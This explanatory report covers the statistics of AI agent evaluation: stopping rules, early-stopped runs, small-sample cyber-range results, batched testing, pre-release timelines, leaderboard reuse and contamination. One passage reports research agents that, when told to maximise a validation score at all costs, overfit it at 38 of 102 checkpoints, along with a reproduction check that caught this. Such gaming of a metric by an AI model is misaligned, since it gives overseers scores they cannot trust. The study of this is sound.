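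Abstentions were the main obstacle on the software benchmarks. After 25% of SWE-bench Verified, the rule met the limit on wrong answers but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. The likely cause is the coverage requirement, since some repositories contribute very few tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, Huang found that 75% of the benchmark was sufficient when the rule required one task fewer from each repository. Chance is unlikely to explain all the abstentions on SWE-bench Verified, because the agents' full scores differed by more than 10 points in 54 of the 78 pairs. If two agents disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error of their difference after 124 tasks is about 4.4 points, so the rule should usually detect a gap that large.

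The rule is also too cautious near the end of a benchmark. It resamples the revealed tasks as if they came from an endless supply, when only a few remain. After 285 of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks, an agent must lead by about 14 tasks for a verdict, again assuming disagreement on a quarter of the tasks. Yet an agent leading by 5 would still be ahead after the last 15 tasks about 99% of the time. Huang also tried a worst-case bound designed for finite sets of tasks, but it was even more cautious.

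Fewer tasks are enough to answer a less demanding question. When Huang asked whether one agent was more than 10 points better, 35% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite were enough. Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest 25% of tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but they never covered all the domains. An evaluator forced to decide from them missed four of the five cases in which one agent was more than 5 points better.

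### What a replay leaves untested

Huang and Shen acknowledge that these results do not validate a live stopping rule. The replay applies the rule once, at a fixed budget, so the error rate for 15% of AppWorld is for an evaluator who checks the results once, after 15% of the tasks. An evaluator who also checks at 5% and 10%, and might stop there, needs group sequential thresholds or a confidence sequence.

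Huang also found the sufficient budgets by searching the same records that supplied the correct answers. A new pair of agents may be much closer in score than most of the recorded pairs, and so need a larger budget. The correct answers also depend partly on luck, because a one-task difference can decide which agent has the higher full score, and repeating the runs might reverse it. The replay measures agreement with one completed set of runs, which is easier to achieve than agreement with the agents' true success rates.

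Live results also don't arrive in random order. When tasks run in parallel, the shortest runs finish first, so an agent that succeeds quickly will look better early on than one that succeeds slowly. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the task order beforehand and waiting for every run in a group to finish before looking at the results.

### Stopping inside a run

An evaluator can also keep all the tasks and end individual runs early. Shi, Sun and colleagues (*EarlyEval*, 2026) describe an agent that fixed a software bug at step 23 of a 45-step run and spent the remaining steps testing. They try to detect such runs, as well as runs that are clearly going to fail.

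One method uses two classifiers trained on recorded runs of other agents on the same benchmark, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the timing of edits, along with the text of the run and, where available, a reference solution. After each step of a new run, they estimate the probability of each outcome. If either estimate reaches a chosen threshold, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted outcome.

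Shi and colleagues tested this on more than 21,000 recorded runs, each time leaving the tested agent out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| Threshold | Steps saved | Correct success predictions | Correct failure predictions | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63% | 88% | 87% | 4.1 points |
| 0.90 | 43% | 92% | 94% | 2.3 points |
| 0.95 | 26% | 94% | 97% | 1.1 points |
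| 0.97 | 17% | 94% | 98% | 0.6 points |

Shi and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.95 for this benchmark, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of 1.35, input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%. The method could be combined with a smaller set of tasks, but tasks of middling difficulty probably also have the outcomes that are hardest to predict. They chose the thresholds on the same test results they report, so the errors may be somewhat larger for new agents.

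Recorded runs are better evidence for testing early stopping than for comparing agents, because a classifier that only watches a run does not affect the steps before it stops the run. A live run would have stopped at the same point. The main risk is that new agents behave differently from those in the classifier's training data. On Terminal-Bench, the classifiers did worse with unfamiliar scaffolds than with unfamiliar models.

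### Cutting off slow successes

Wrong predictions change an agent's score by

(share stopped as successes × share of these that were wrong) − (share stopped as failures × share of these that were wrong).

At the 0.95 threshold on SWE-bench Verified, this is 20.4% × 6.1% − 14.4% × 3.3%, or about +0.8 points, so the two kinds of error partly cancel out. On Terminal-Bench and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks with many different tools, success predictions were unreliable or almost never reached the threshold. Shi and colleagues therefore stopped only the runs predicted to fail when ranking agents on those two benchmarks.

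With that rule, errors can only lower a score, because each error is an eventual success recorded as a failure. The average loss was 0.9 points on Toolathlon and 0.9 or 2.0 points on Terminal-Bench, depending on what was left out of the training data. But the loss varied between agents. In one Terminal-Bench test, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.2 points with the Claude Code scaffold and 4.6 points with OpenHands, which changes the comparison between the scaffolds by 3.4 points.

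A fixed limit on the length of runs has the same effect. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks but needs more than 100 steps for a quarter of its successes, while another solves 35% and always finishes within 100 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, the first agent scores 30% and the second 35%. More runs at the same limit would increase statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

An evaluator can measure this bias by letting a random fifth of the runs marked for stopping continue to the end. Each success among them represents about five among all the marked runs, so the evaluator can correct the score. This gives up about a fifth of the saving, and the correction is imprecise on a small benchmark. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for comparing versions during development and full runs for official scores.

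### Ten attempts at one network

Some agent evaluations consist of a single long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in results published in April 2026. In May, AISI reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

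For 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in about 2.5% of 10-run tests. If it were 65%, the model would succeed three times or fewer in about 2.5% of them. The interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is 26% to 88%.

The two intervals overlap widely, and Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37, so these counts alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better. To detect a difference between true rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. Other evidence points to an improvement. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*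 also describes the April version of the model as much stronger than an early internal one.

A sequential test could have directed further attempts to where they were most useful. In the SPRT of a 20% success rate against 50%, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a likelihood ratio of 0.58, which is too close to 1 for a verdict. With 6 successes, the ratio is 37, well above the bound of 9. Any verdict would apply only to this network.

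Partial progress reveals differences between models that never finish the attack. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with about 16 for Claude 4.6. But ten attempts don't give 320 independent results, since a model stuck at one step can't reach the later ones. The margin of error for the average therefore has to be calculated from the variation between attempts.

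The token limit matters here as well. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that GPT-4o's progress on this network levelled off early, while the newest models' progress was still rising steeply beyond 1 million tokens. A low limit would therefore have reduced the newest models' measured progress the most.

### Extra attempts and a different question

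One success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack. An attacker who can try repeatedly may succeed even if most attempts fail. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 30%, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 66% for three attempts and 97% for ten. But p is uncertain, and its interval of 7% to 65% implies a range of 19% to 96% for three attempts.

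The number of attempts also affects how many tasks a model appears to solve. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, the count of solved problems was 2 under the fixed official budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts. The lower count measures what a model achieves with a stated amount of effort. The higher count shows what is possible with more tries, so readers can compare it between models only if they know how many tries each had.

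For example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 problems on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, it solves one problem on average. With ten, it solves about eight, although the model is no better.

Extra attempts can also distort an estimate of the success rate. If an evaluator repeats a problem until the model solves it and then divides one success by the number of attempts, a true rate of 10% comes out at 26% on average, because the evaluator always stops on a success. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this error, and the evaluator can report any later attempts separately.

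## How many rounds are worth the wait

A test can have any number of rounds, from a single batch to one round per run. More rounds usually save runs but take longer, and the first few bring most of the saving.

### Sixty runs of twelve hours

If the evaluator has enough machines to carry out all the runs of a round in parallel,

total time = rounds × (run time + analysis time).

The run time here is how long the slowest run in the round takes. The analysis time covers scoring, checking the logs for broken runs and deciding whether to continue.

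Suppose an evaluator can afford 60 runs of 12 hours each, and analysis takes another 12 hours, so that a round lasts one day. The question is whether the model solves 40% or 60% of a class of tasks. After each round, the evaluator stops if successes and failures differ by at least 8, and declares the rate that the results favour. If the test reaches 60 runs, the majority decides, with a coin toss for a tie. Each run uses a new item and the runs are independent. If the true rate is 40% or 60%, exact calculation gives:

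| Design | Longest possible time | Expected runs | Expected time | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 60 | 1 day | 60 | 1 day | 6.0% |
| Up to three rounds of 20 | 3 days | 42.8 | 2.1 days | 6.2% |
| One run at a time | 60 days | 33.2 | 33 days | 6.8% |

At PaperBench's $475 a run, three rounds save about $8,200 on average and take about one extra day. Going from three rounds to one run at a time saves another $4,600 but adds 31 days. Software that applies the stopping rule immediately would cut the time for one run at a time from 33 days to about 17, but nobody would check for a broken run before the next one starts.

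The saving also depends on the model's true rate. At 80%, the three-round design needs about 22 runs and the fully sequential one about 13. At 50%, halfway between the two hypotheses, they need about 51 and 43.

A batch loses much of its speed advantage when fewer machines are available. With 20 machines, the 60 runs take three waves totaling 36 hours, plus 12 hours for analysis, or two days in all. The three-round design takes 2.1 days on average on the same machines. With a single machine, the batch takes a month, and testing one run at a time with automatic stopping is faster and cheaper.

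Waiting is hardly a problem for short tasks. If each run lasts one minute and software checks the result, 60 runs in a row take an hour.

### Batched bandits

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied how much a decision-maker loses when they can look at the data only a few times. Much of this theory of limited adaptivity concerns bandit problems, named after slot machines. In the simplest version, a decision-maker has T trials and assigns each one to either of two options with unknown average rewards. The loss, called regret, is

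regret = (difference between the two average rewards) × (expected number of trials given to the worse option).

In a clinical trial, the options are treatments, and regret measures the harm to patients who received the worse one. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) asked in *Batched Bandit Problems* how small regret can be when results arrive in a few rounds. Their policy splits each round's patients equally between two treatments until a statistical test shows that one is better, then gives that treatment to all the remaining patients. If the test is still undecided before the last round, everyone in that round gets the treatment with the higher average result so far, because there is no later round in which to use new information.

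The table shows how the worst-case regret grows with T under this policy, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Worst-case regret | With 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 116 |
| No limit | T^(1/2) | 100 |

Matching the last row takes about log₂(ln T) rounds, which is 3.2 for ten thousand trials and only 3.8 for a million.

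The rounds have to grow in size for this to work. With three rounds and 10,000 trials, the policy's first two checks of the results come after roughly 190 and 2,700 trials. With three equal rounds, the first check would come after 3,333 trials, and about 1,667 of those would have gone to the worse option even if it was obviously worse.

In simulations with normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, Perchet and colleagues found that their policy had lower regret with five rounds than UCB2, an established algorithm, had with about 50. UCB2 did better in most of their other comparisons, but in a health study that measures outcomes after six months, it would take up to 28 years, compared with 1.5 years for their policy.

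*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the theory to more than two options and finds that the number of rounds needed still grows only as log log T. It also proves that basing each round's size on earlier results does not improve these rates. On the order of log T rounds are needed if regret must also be as low as possible whenever one option is clearly better. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives guarantees for every number of rounds from 1 to T.

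Evaluators seldom want to minimise regret, since running a weak model harms nobody. The closest case is a search for the best performance a model can reach. For example, an evaluator who has two scaffolds and wants as many successful attacks on a test network as possible gives up some expected successes with every run on the worse scaffold.

### Finding the best of several models

An evaluator who wants to know which of n models is best has a different problem, because only the final answer counts. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) describes it as finding the k of n coins most likely to land heads. The paper's algorithm tosses every coin equally often, keeps those with the best results and repeats this with the remaining coins. Each round keeps a much smaller fraction than the one before, because with fewer coins left, each can be tossed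 more often.

With r rounds, the number of tosses needed is proportional to

(n/Δ²) × (log⁽ʳ⁾ n + log(k/δ)),

where Δ is the gap between the k-th and the next-best coin, δ is the permitted probability of error, and log⁽ʳ⁾ n means taking the logarithm r times (and never going below 1). The first term shrinks extremely fast. For 65,536 coins and logarithms to base 2, it is 16 with one round, 4 with two, 2 with three and 1 with four. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that five rounds are enough to achieve the best possible worst case for any realistic number of coins, and they prove that no algorithm can do it in substantially fewer rounds as n grows.

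For sixteen models and a 5% error rate, the bracketed expression is 8.3 with one round, 6.3 with two and 5.3 with three. The formula omits constants, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a second round saves about a quarter of the runs and a third round saves about a sixth of the remaining runs.

The formula is for the worst case, in which all the losing models may be equally close to the winner. On most leaderboards many models are far behind, so an evaluator can drop them after a small first round and save more. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of earlier algorithms, the methods that take full advantage of this need more rounds.

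### One model's success rate

Neither set of results applies directly to a test of one model, because the evaluator has no other option to move runs to. If the evaluator wants a success rate with a given margin of error, and draws the items at random, one round is nearly always enough. Early results can then change only the number of runs needed, which depends on the success rate. A margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs at a rate of 50% and 35 at a rate of 10%. The evaluator can estimate the rate roughly from a small first round and do the remaining runs in a second.

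For a decision between two success rates, such as 40% and 60%, sequential testing saves at most a constant factor. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same mathematical problem with several language models giving noisy answers to one yes-or-no question. When each answer carries little information, the best fixed plan costs four times as much as the best sequential one.

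That factor of four is a limit for extremely small error rates. By the normal approximation, a batch needs about 2.0 times as many runs as an SPRT when both error rates are 5%, 2.4 times as many at 1%, and 3.3 times as many at one in a million. Li and colleagues include a penalty for waiting, but in their model the queries go out one at a time, so the comparison seems to leave out the time a batch saves by running in parallel.

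The advice to make each round larger than the last does apply here, for a similar reason. The number of runs needed to show that a model is above a threshold is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from that threshold. A model 40 points above needs about a sixteenth as many runs as a model 10 points above. An evaluator who doesn't know the distance could plan to check the results after 15, 60 and 240 runs, using stopping thresholds from a group sequential test. Three equal rounds of 80 would waste most of the first round on a model that is far above the threshold.

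Adaptive item selection needs few rounds too. If a model of average ability answers fifteen items of matching difficulty and discrimination 1, the standard error of its ability is about 0.5. Items whose difficulty is 0.5 away from its ability still provide 94% of the information of perfectly matched ones. After those fifteen items, the evaluator can therefore choose all the rest at once and lose little information. Some methods in the survey by Ling and colleagues start with a cheap probe of the model, then give it a fixed set of items chosen for it. As they point out, this is worthwhile only if the probe costs much less than the tests it saves.

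### How long outside evaluators have

Before a release, the developer's schedule limits the number of rounds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days. It describes the usual allowance as days rather than weeks.

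*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists individual cases. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list from developers' and evaluators' reports, and humans only spot-checked it, so single entries may contain errors. The last two columns show how many rounds would fit if a round took one day, as in the example above, or two days, as with MLE-bench's 24-hour runs plus a day of analysis.

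| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported period | One-day rounds | Two-day rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week | 7 | 3 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks | 15 to 21 | 7 to 10 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 21 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | under a week | up to 6 | up to 3 |
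| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 14 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 8 | 4 |

None of these periods was long enough for 60 runs done one at a time, or even for the 33 that a one-at-a-time test needs on average. The three-round design fits into all of them if each round takes a day, though it would have taken up the whole period for Claude Opus 4.6. The list covers only releases with a published duration, so it may not be typical.

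The evaluator can run fewer rounds than the table shows, because setting up the tests and writing up the results also take time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received the first checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on 4 November and delivered preliminary findings on 14 November, so only work done in ten of the fourteen days could influence those findings. If set-up takes two days of a seven-day week and writing takes one, there is time for four one-day rounds.

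A change of checkpoint can shorten the test further. If the two versions behave differently, an evaluator can't pool their results, and a sequential test has to start again. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before release. Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

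Evaluators may also have several versions to test at once. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. Testing both versions doubles the number of runs, and reading the reasoning adds analysis time to every round.

Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That would allow 20 one-day rounds or 10 two-day rounds. The IAPS policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* argues that METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous testing. More time would be useful mainly for work other than extra rounds. Charnock and colleagues mention designing tests for the particular model, fixing faults and repeating runs. They also note that longer periods take up developers'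 staff and can delay releases.

### When one round is enough

If each run takes 24 hours and the evaluator has three working days, only a batch design fits in the time available. A batch also makes sense when runs are cheap and machines are plentiful, as on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or when the developer pays for the tokens and the evaluator has no secret items to protect.

Ling and colleagues note that close comparisons between models may need almost the full benchmark whatever the stopping rule. In the example of 60 runs, a model with a true rate of 50% goes through all three rounds in 69% of tests. An evaluator who expects such a result will probably wait three days for a verdict and save few runs.

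A batch also suits evaluators who want to publish a table of scores, because every model can answer the same items and outsiders can repeat the test exactly. Early stopping weakens these advantages even if all the models receive the items in the same order. Models whose tests stop early have no results for the later items, and the stopping rule biases their observed scores.

Even then, a small pilot is usually worth the wait. If a faulty tool spoils a batch of 60 PaperBench runs, the evaluator loses $28,500 and perhaps the only day available. Three pilot runs cost $1,425 and would reveal many such faults. The pilot runs can count toward the 60 if nothing needs repair and the evaluator keeps the same plan whatever the pilot scores are.

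## Reusing a test while developers improve the model

The designs described so far test a model that stays the same. During development, an evaluator tests one version, the developer changes the model in response to the score, and the evaluator runs the same test on the next version. The scores gradually become less trustworthy, even if every item stays secret, because each choice between versions favours whichever one happens to do well on those particular items.

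### The best of 27 equal variants

Picking the version with the highest score is enough to make that score overstate the version's true success rate. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model on 400 items each, and all have a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is 2.5 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.0 on average, so the winning version scores about 55% on average, two standard errors too high. The average excess is 0.85 standard errors with 3 versions, 1.54 with 10 and 3.24 with 1,000.

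Variants of one model tend to fail the same items. This reduces the upward bias in the best variant's score, because shared luck doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If the correlation between their item scores is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the bias for the best of 27 variants is 1.4 standard errors.

Variants usually also differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score gives some real improvement. If the true success rates vary as much as the measurement error does, the highest score among 27 variants will be about 2.8 standard errors above the average, and half of that lead will be due to luck.

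### Questions chosen from earlier answers

If the developer settles on k variants before seeing any scores, a standard bound covers all of them at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give it as

P(any score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n),

where n is the number of items. To keep this probability below δ, the evaluator needs ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) items. For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, that is 738 items for one variant, 1,397 for 27 and 2,120 for 1,000. The number grows only with the logarithm of k.

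The bound does not apply when later variants depend on earlier scores. The theory of this situation is called adaptive data analysis, and Blum and Hardt illustrate the danger with an attack. The attacker submits 1,000 randomly filled answer sheets to a secret test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each item with the majority vote of the sheets kept. These sheets agree with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The final sheet scores about 71%, compared with about 55% for the best random sheet, although the attacker has learned nothing that would help with new items.

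The attacker's gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n) for k questions and n items, so an evaluator who reports exact scores may need a number of items proportional to k. Adding carefully chosen random noise to the scores makes the required number roughly proportional to √k instead. If the questions are fixed in advance, going from 100 questions to 10,000 at the 5-point error and 95% confidence used above raises the number of items by about 56%, from 1,659 to 2,580. If the questions depend on earlier answers, the same increase requires 10 times as many items with noise and 100 times as many without.

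The √k figure applies for a fixed accuracy and a fixed probability of failure, when the items are drawn independently from the class of tasks. It holds even if the questioner is trying to mislead the evaluator. In both cases, the number of items needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, ignoring logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no method with a practical running time can accurately answer many more than n² such questions.

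### The reusable holdout

An evaluator can do better than √k by revealing less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The developer has a practice set to use freely, and the evaluator keeps a secret holdout set. For each new version, the evaluator

1. calculates the average score on both sets;
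2. compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold;
3. returns the practice score if the gap is below the threshold, so that the developer learns only that the practice score is about right;
4. otherwise returns the holdout score with some noise added, and subtracts one from a budget B.

When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering. With m questions, a permitted error τ and a probability of failure β, the number of holdout items needed is of the order of

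(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))).

The first factor is the test size needed for m questions fixed in advance. The second depends on how often the practice score is misleading. If it misleads only a few times, the developer can ask a very large number of questions. If it misleads every time, B has to be as large as m, and the required test size again grows roughly as √m.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data, with 10,000 examples each in the training and holdout sets. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. An analyst checked 10,000 attributes against both sets and built a classifier from 500 that seemed to predict the labels. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit the holdout set.

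The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. For 100 questions, a 5-point error, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof requires about 5.5 million holdout items. An agent benchmark of 100 tasks is far too small for the guarantee to apply, though the idea of confirming the developer's own estimate is still useful.

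### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose reporting only the best score so far, rather than a score for every version. The evaluator chooses a step size η. If a new version beats the published best by more than η, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes the old best again.

With a step of 2 points and a published best of 60%, versions that score 52% and 61.3% both get the answer "60%". A version that scores 63.1% raises the published best to 64%, and the next version must score above 66% to raise it again.

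The published score can rise at most about 1/η times, which limits the number of different sequences of answers that the developer could receive. Each sequence leads to one particular series of versions, so the evaluator can apply the bound for questions fixed in advance to all of these versions together. With the best choice of η, the error of the published score is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

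The number of submissions k now appears only in the logarithm, as it does for questions fixed in advance. But with the power of 1/3, halving the error takes about eight times as many items, rather than four times as many. The constants are also large. For 100 submissions, with η and ε both at 5 points, the proof requires about 40,000 items for a total error of 10 points.

Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a version without a preset step, which publishes a new score if it beats the old best by more than one standard error of the difference. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle.

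The method also has to treat all of a developer's submissions as coming from one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

The Ladder has a more serious weakness for language models, which compete on many tasks at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection fails if users can weight the tasks as they like. A version that isn't the best overall may be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions count as new records. The number of test items needed still grows with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but it grows with √k again when the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k.

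They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission before the final one was a random rule for sending each question to one of two models, and the final submission combined the rules that had done well. In one setting, the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. In the other, it published a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final submission came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones.

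| Benchmark | Submissions | Overall records only | Task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61% | 100% |

Requiring a minimum improvement of half a point reduced the rates on HELM Capabilities to 8% and 67%. An outside evaluator would notice 32,768 submissions, but a developer with a private copy of a benchmark could test that many unobserved. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

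### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these comparisons. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

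If all 27 variants had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high. How much of the top variant's lead was real depends on how much the variants differed, which outsiders can't tell without the scores. Singh and colleagues therefore ask the operators to publish the scores of all private variants. They also suggest limiting how many variants a company can test at a time, to three for example. If a company ran only one such round of tests, that limit would reduce the largest expected excess from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. The operators could also discard the votes from private testing and score the released model on new ones, which would remove the luck and keep the real improvement.

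Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. New votes would not correct for this kind of gain, because the model has become better at the sort of prompt Arena users write.

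In a policy published in December 2024, the leaderboard's operators promised to sample models consistently, but Singh and colleagues report that the disparities continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before release. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and submitted private variants for the study.

### Why reuse often does little harm

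The theory describes the worst case, and results in ordinary research have been much better. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that accuracy was lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

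One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes, which shrinks the selection effect, as in the example of the 27 variants. Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

Bertran and colleagues tested this with research agents based on Claude Opus. The agents developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and checked their progress up to several hundred times against the same validation set. Scores on the validation set and on untouched data stayed close throughout. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether each version beat the previous best.

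Bertran and colleagues guarantee the accuracy of each new best version's score, within a margin, when a test gives this one-bit feedback. After 50 submissions and 7 improvements on 5,000 items, the score is within 4.7 points of the true value, with 95% confidence for all the improvements together. The observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

These test sets were large, which limits what the results imply for agent evaluations. Seven of the eight validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the eighth had 5 million tokens of text. With 100 items, the same formula gives a margin of 33 points. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score among them will exceed their true score by about half a point on 50,000 items and 10 points on 100, by chance alone.

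The result also depends on the agents' access and instructions. When Bertran and colleagues let the agents see the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. To detect this, they had a new agent try to reproduce each result from a description of at most 128 tokens, without the validation data. It failed at all 38 of those checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. An outside evaluator could use a similar check if the developer shared the training data and methods.

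Less extreme tuning can also do some harm. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, who found that tuning a model's settings on a validation set often overfits slightly and occasionally produces a worse model than the default settings would.

### Leaked items and faulty items

Reuse differs from contamination, in which test items or their solutions end up in the training data. The score on a 500-item test gives developers at most nine bits of information about the items, while a leaked solution can reveal an entire answer. Limiting the feedback developers receive therefore protects against reuse but not against leaks.

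SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software faults, shows how hard it is to separate such problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To check whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

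Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a score near 80% could reflect both. A model that has seen the original solution may pass a faulty test by reproducing details missing from the task description. New items from the same source would show the combined effect of reuse and contamination, but they would probably contain similar faults. Changing benchmarks doesn't necessarily help either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

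The way an evaluator chooses tasks to audit can also bias the score. An evaluator who checks only the tasks that models fail will find correct answers marked wrong but miss wrong answers marked correct, so the repairs can only raise scores. The evaluator can avoid this by also auditing a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

### Item exposure in adaptive tests

Adaptive tests use fewer items per model, but they reuse their best items often. This caused a problem in 1994 for the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for graduate schools. According to Viadero (1998), the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 people to take the test and memorise questions. Those who went later saw many of the same questions, so Kaplan could reconstruct much of the exam.

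The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, briefly suspended the computerised version. It had no evidence that students had cheated in this way, according to Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994). Kaplan claimed that anyone taking the test twice within six months would know half the questions. ETS denied this but promised more question pools and hundreds more questions, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests, quotes later testimony from the president of ETS. She conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given the next test-taker a substantial advantage. ETS sued Kaplan for copying its questions, and in 1998 Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000.

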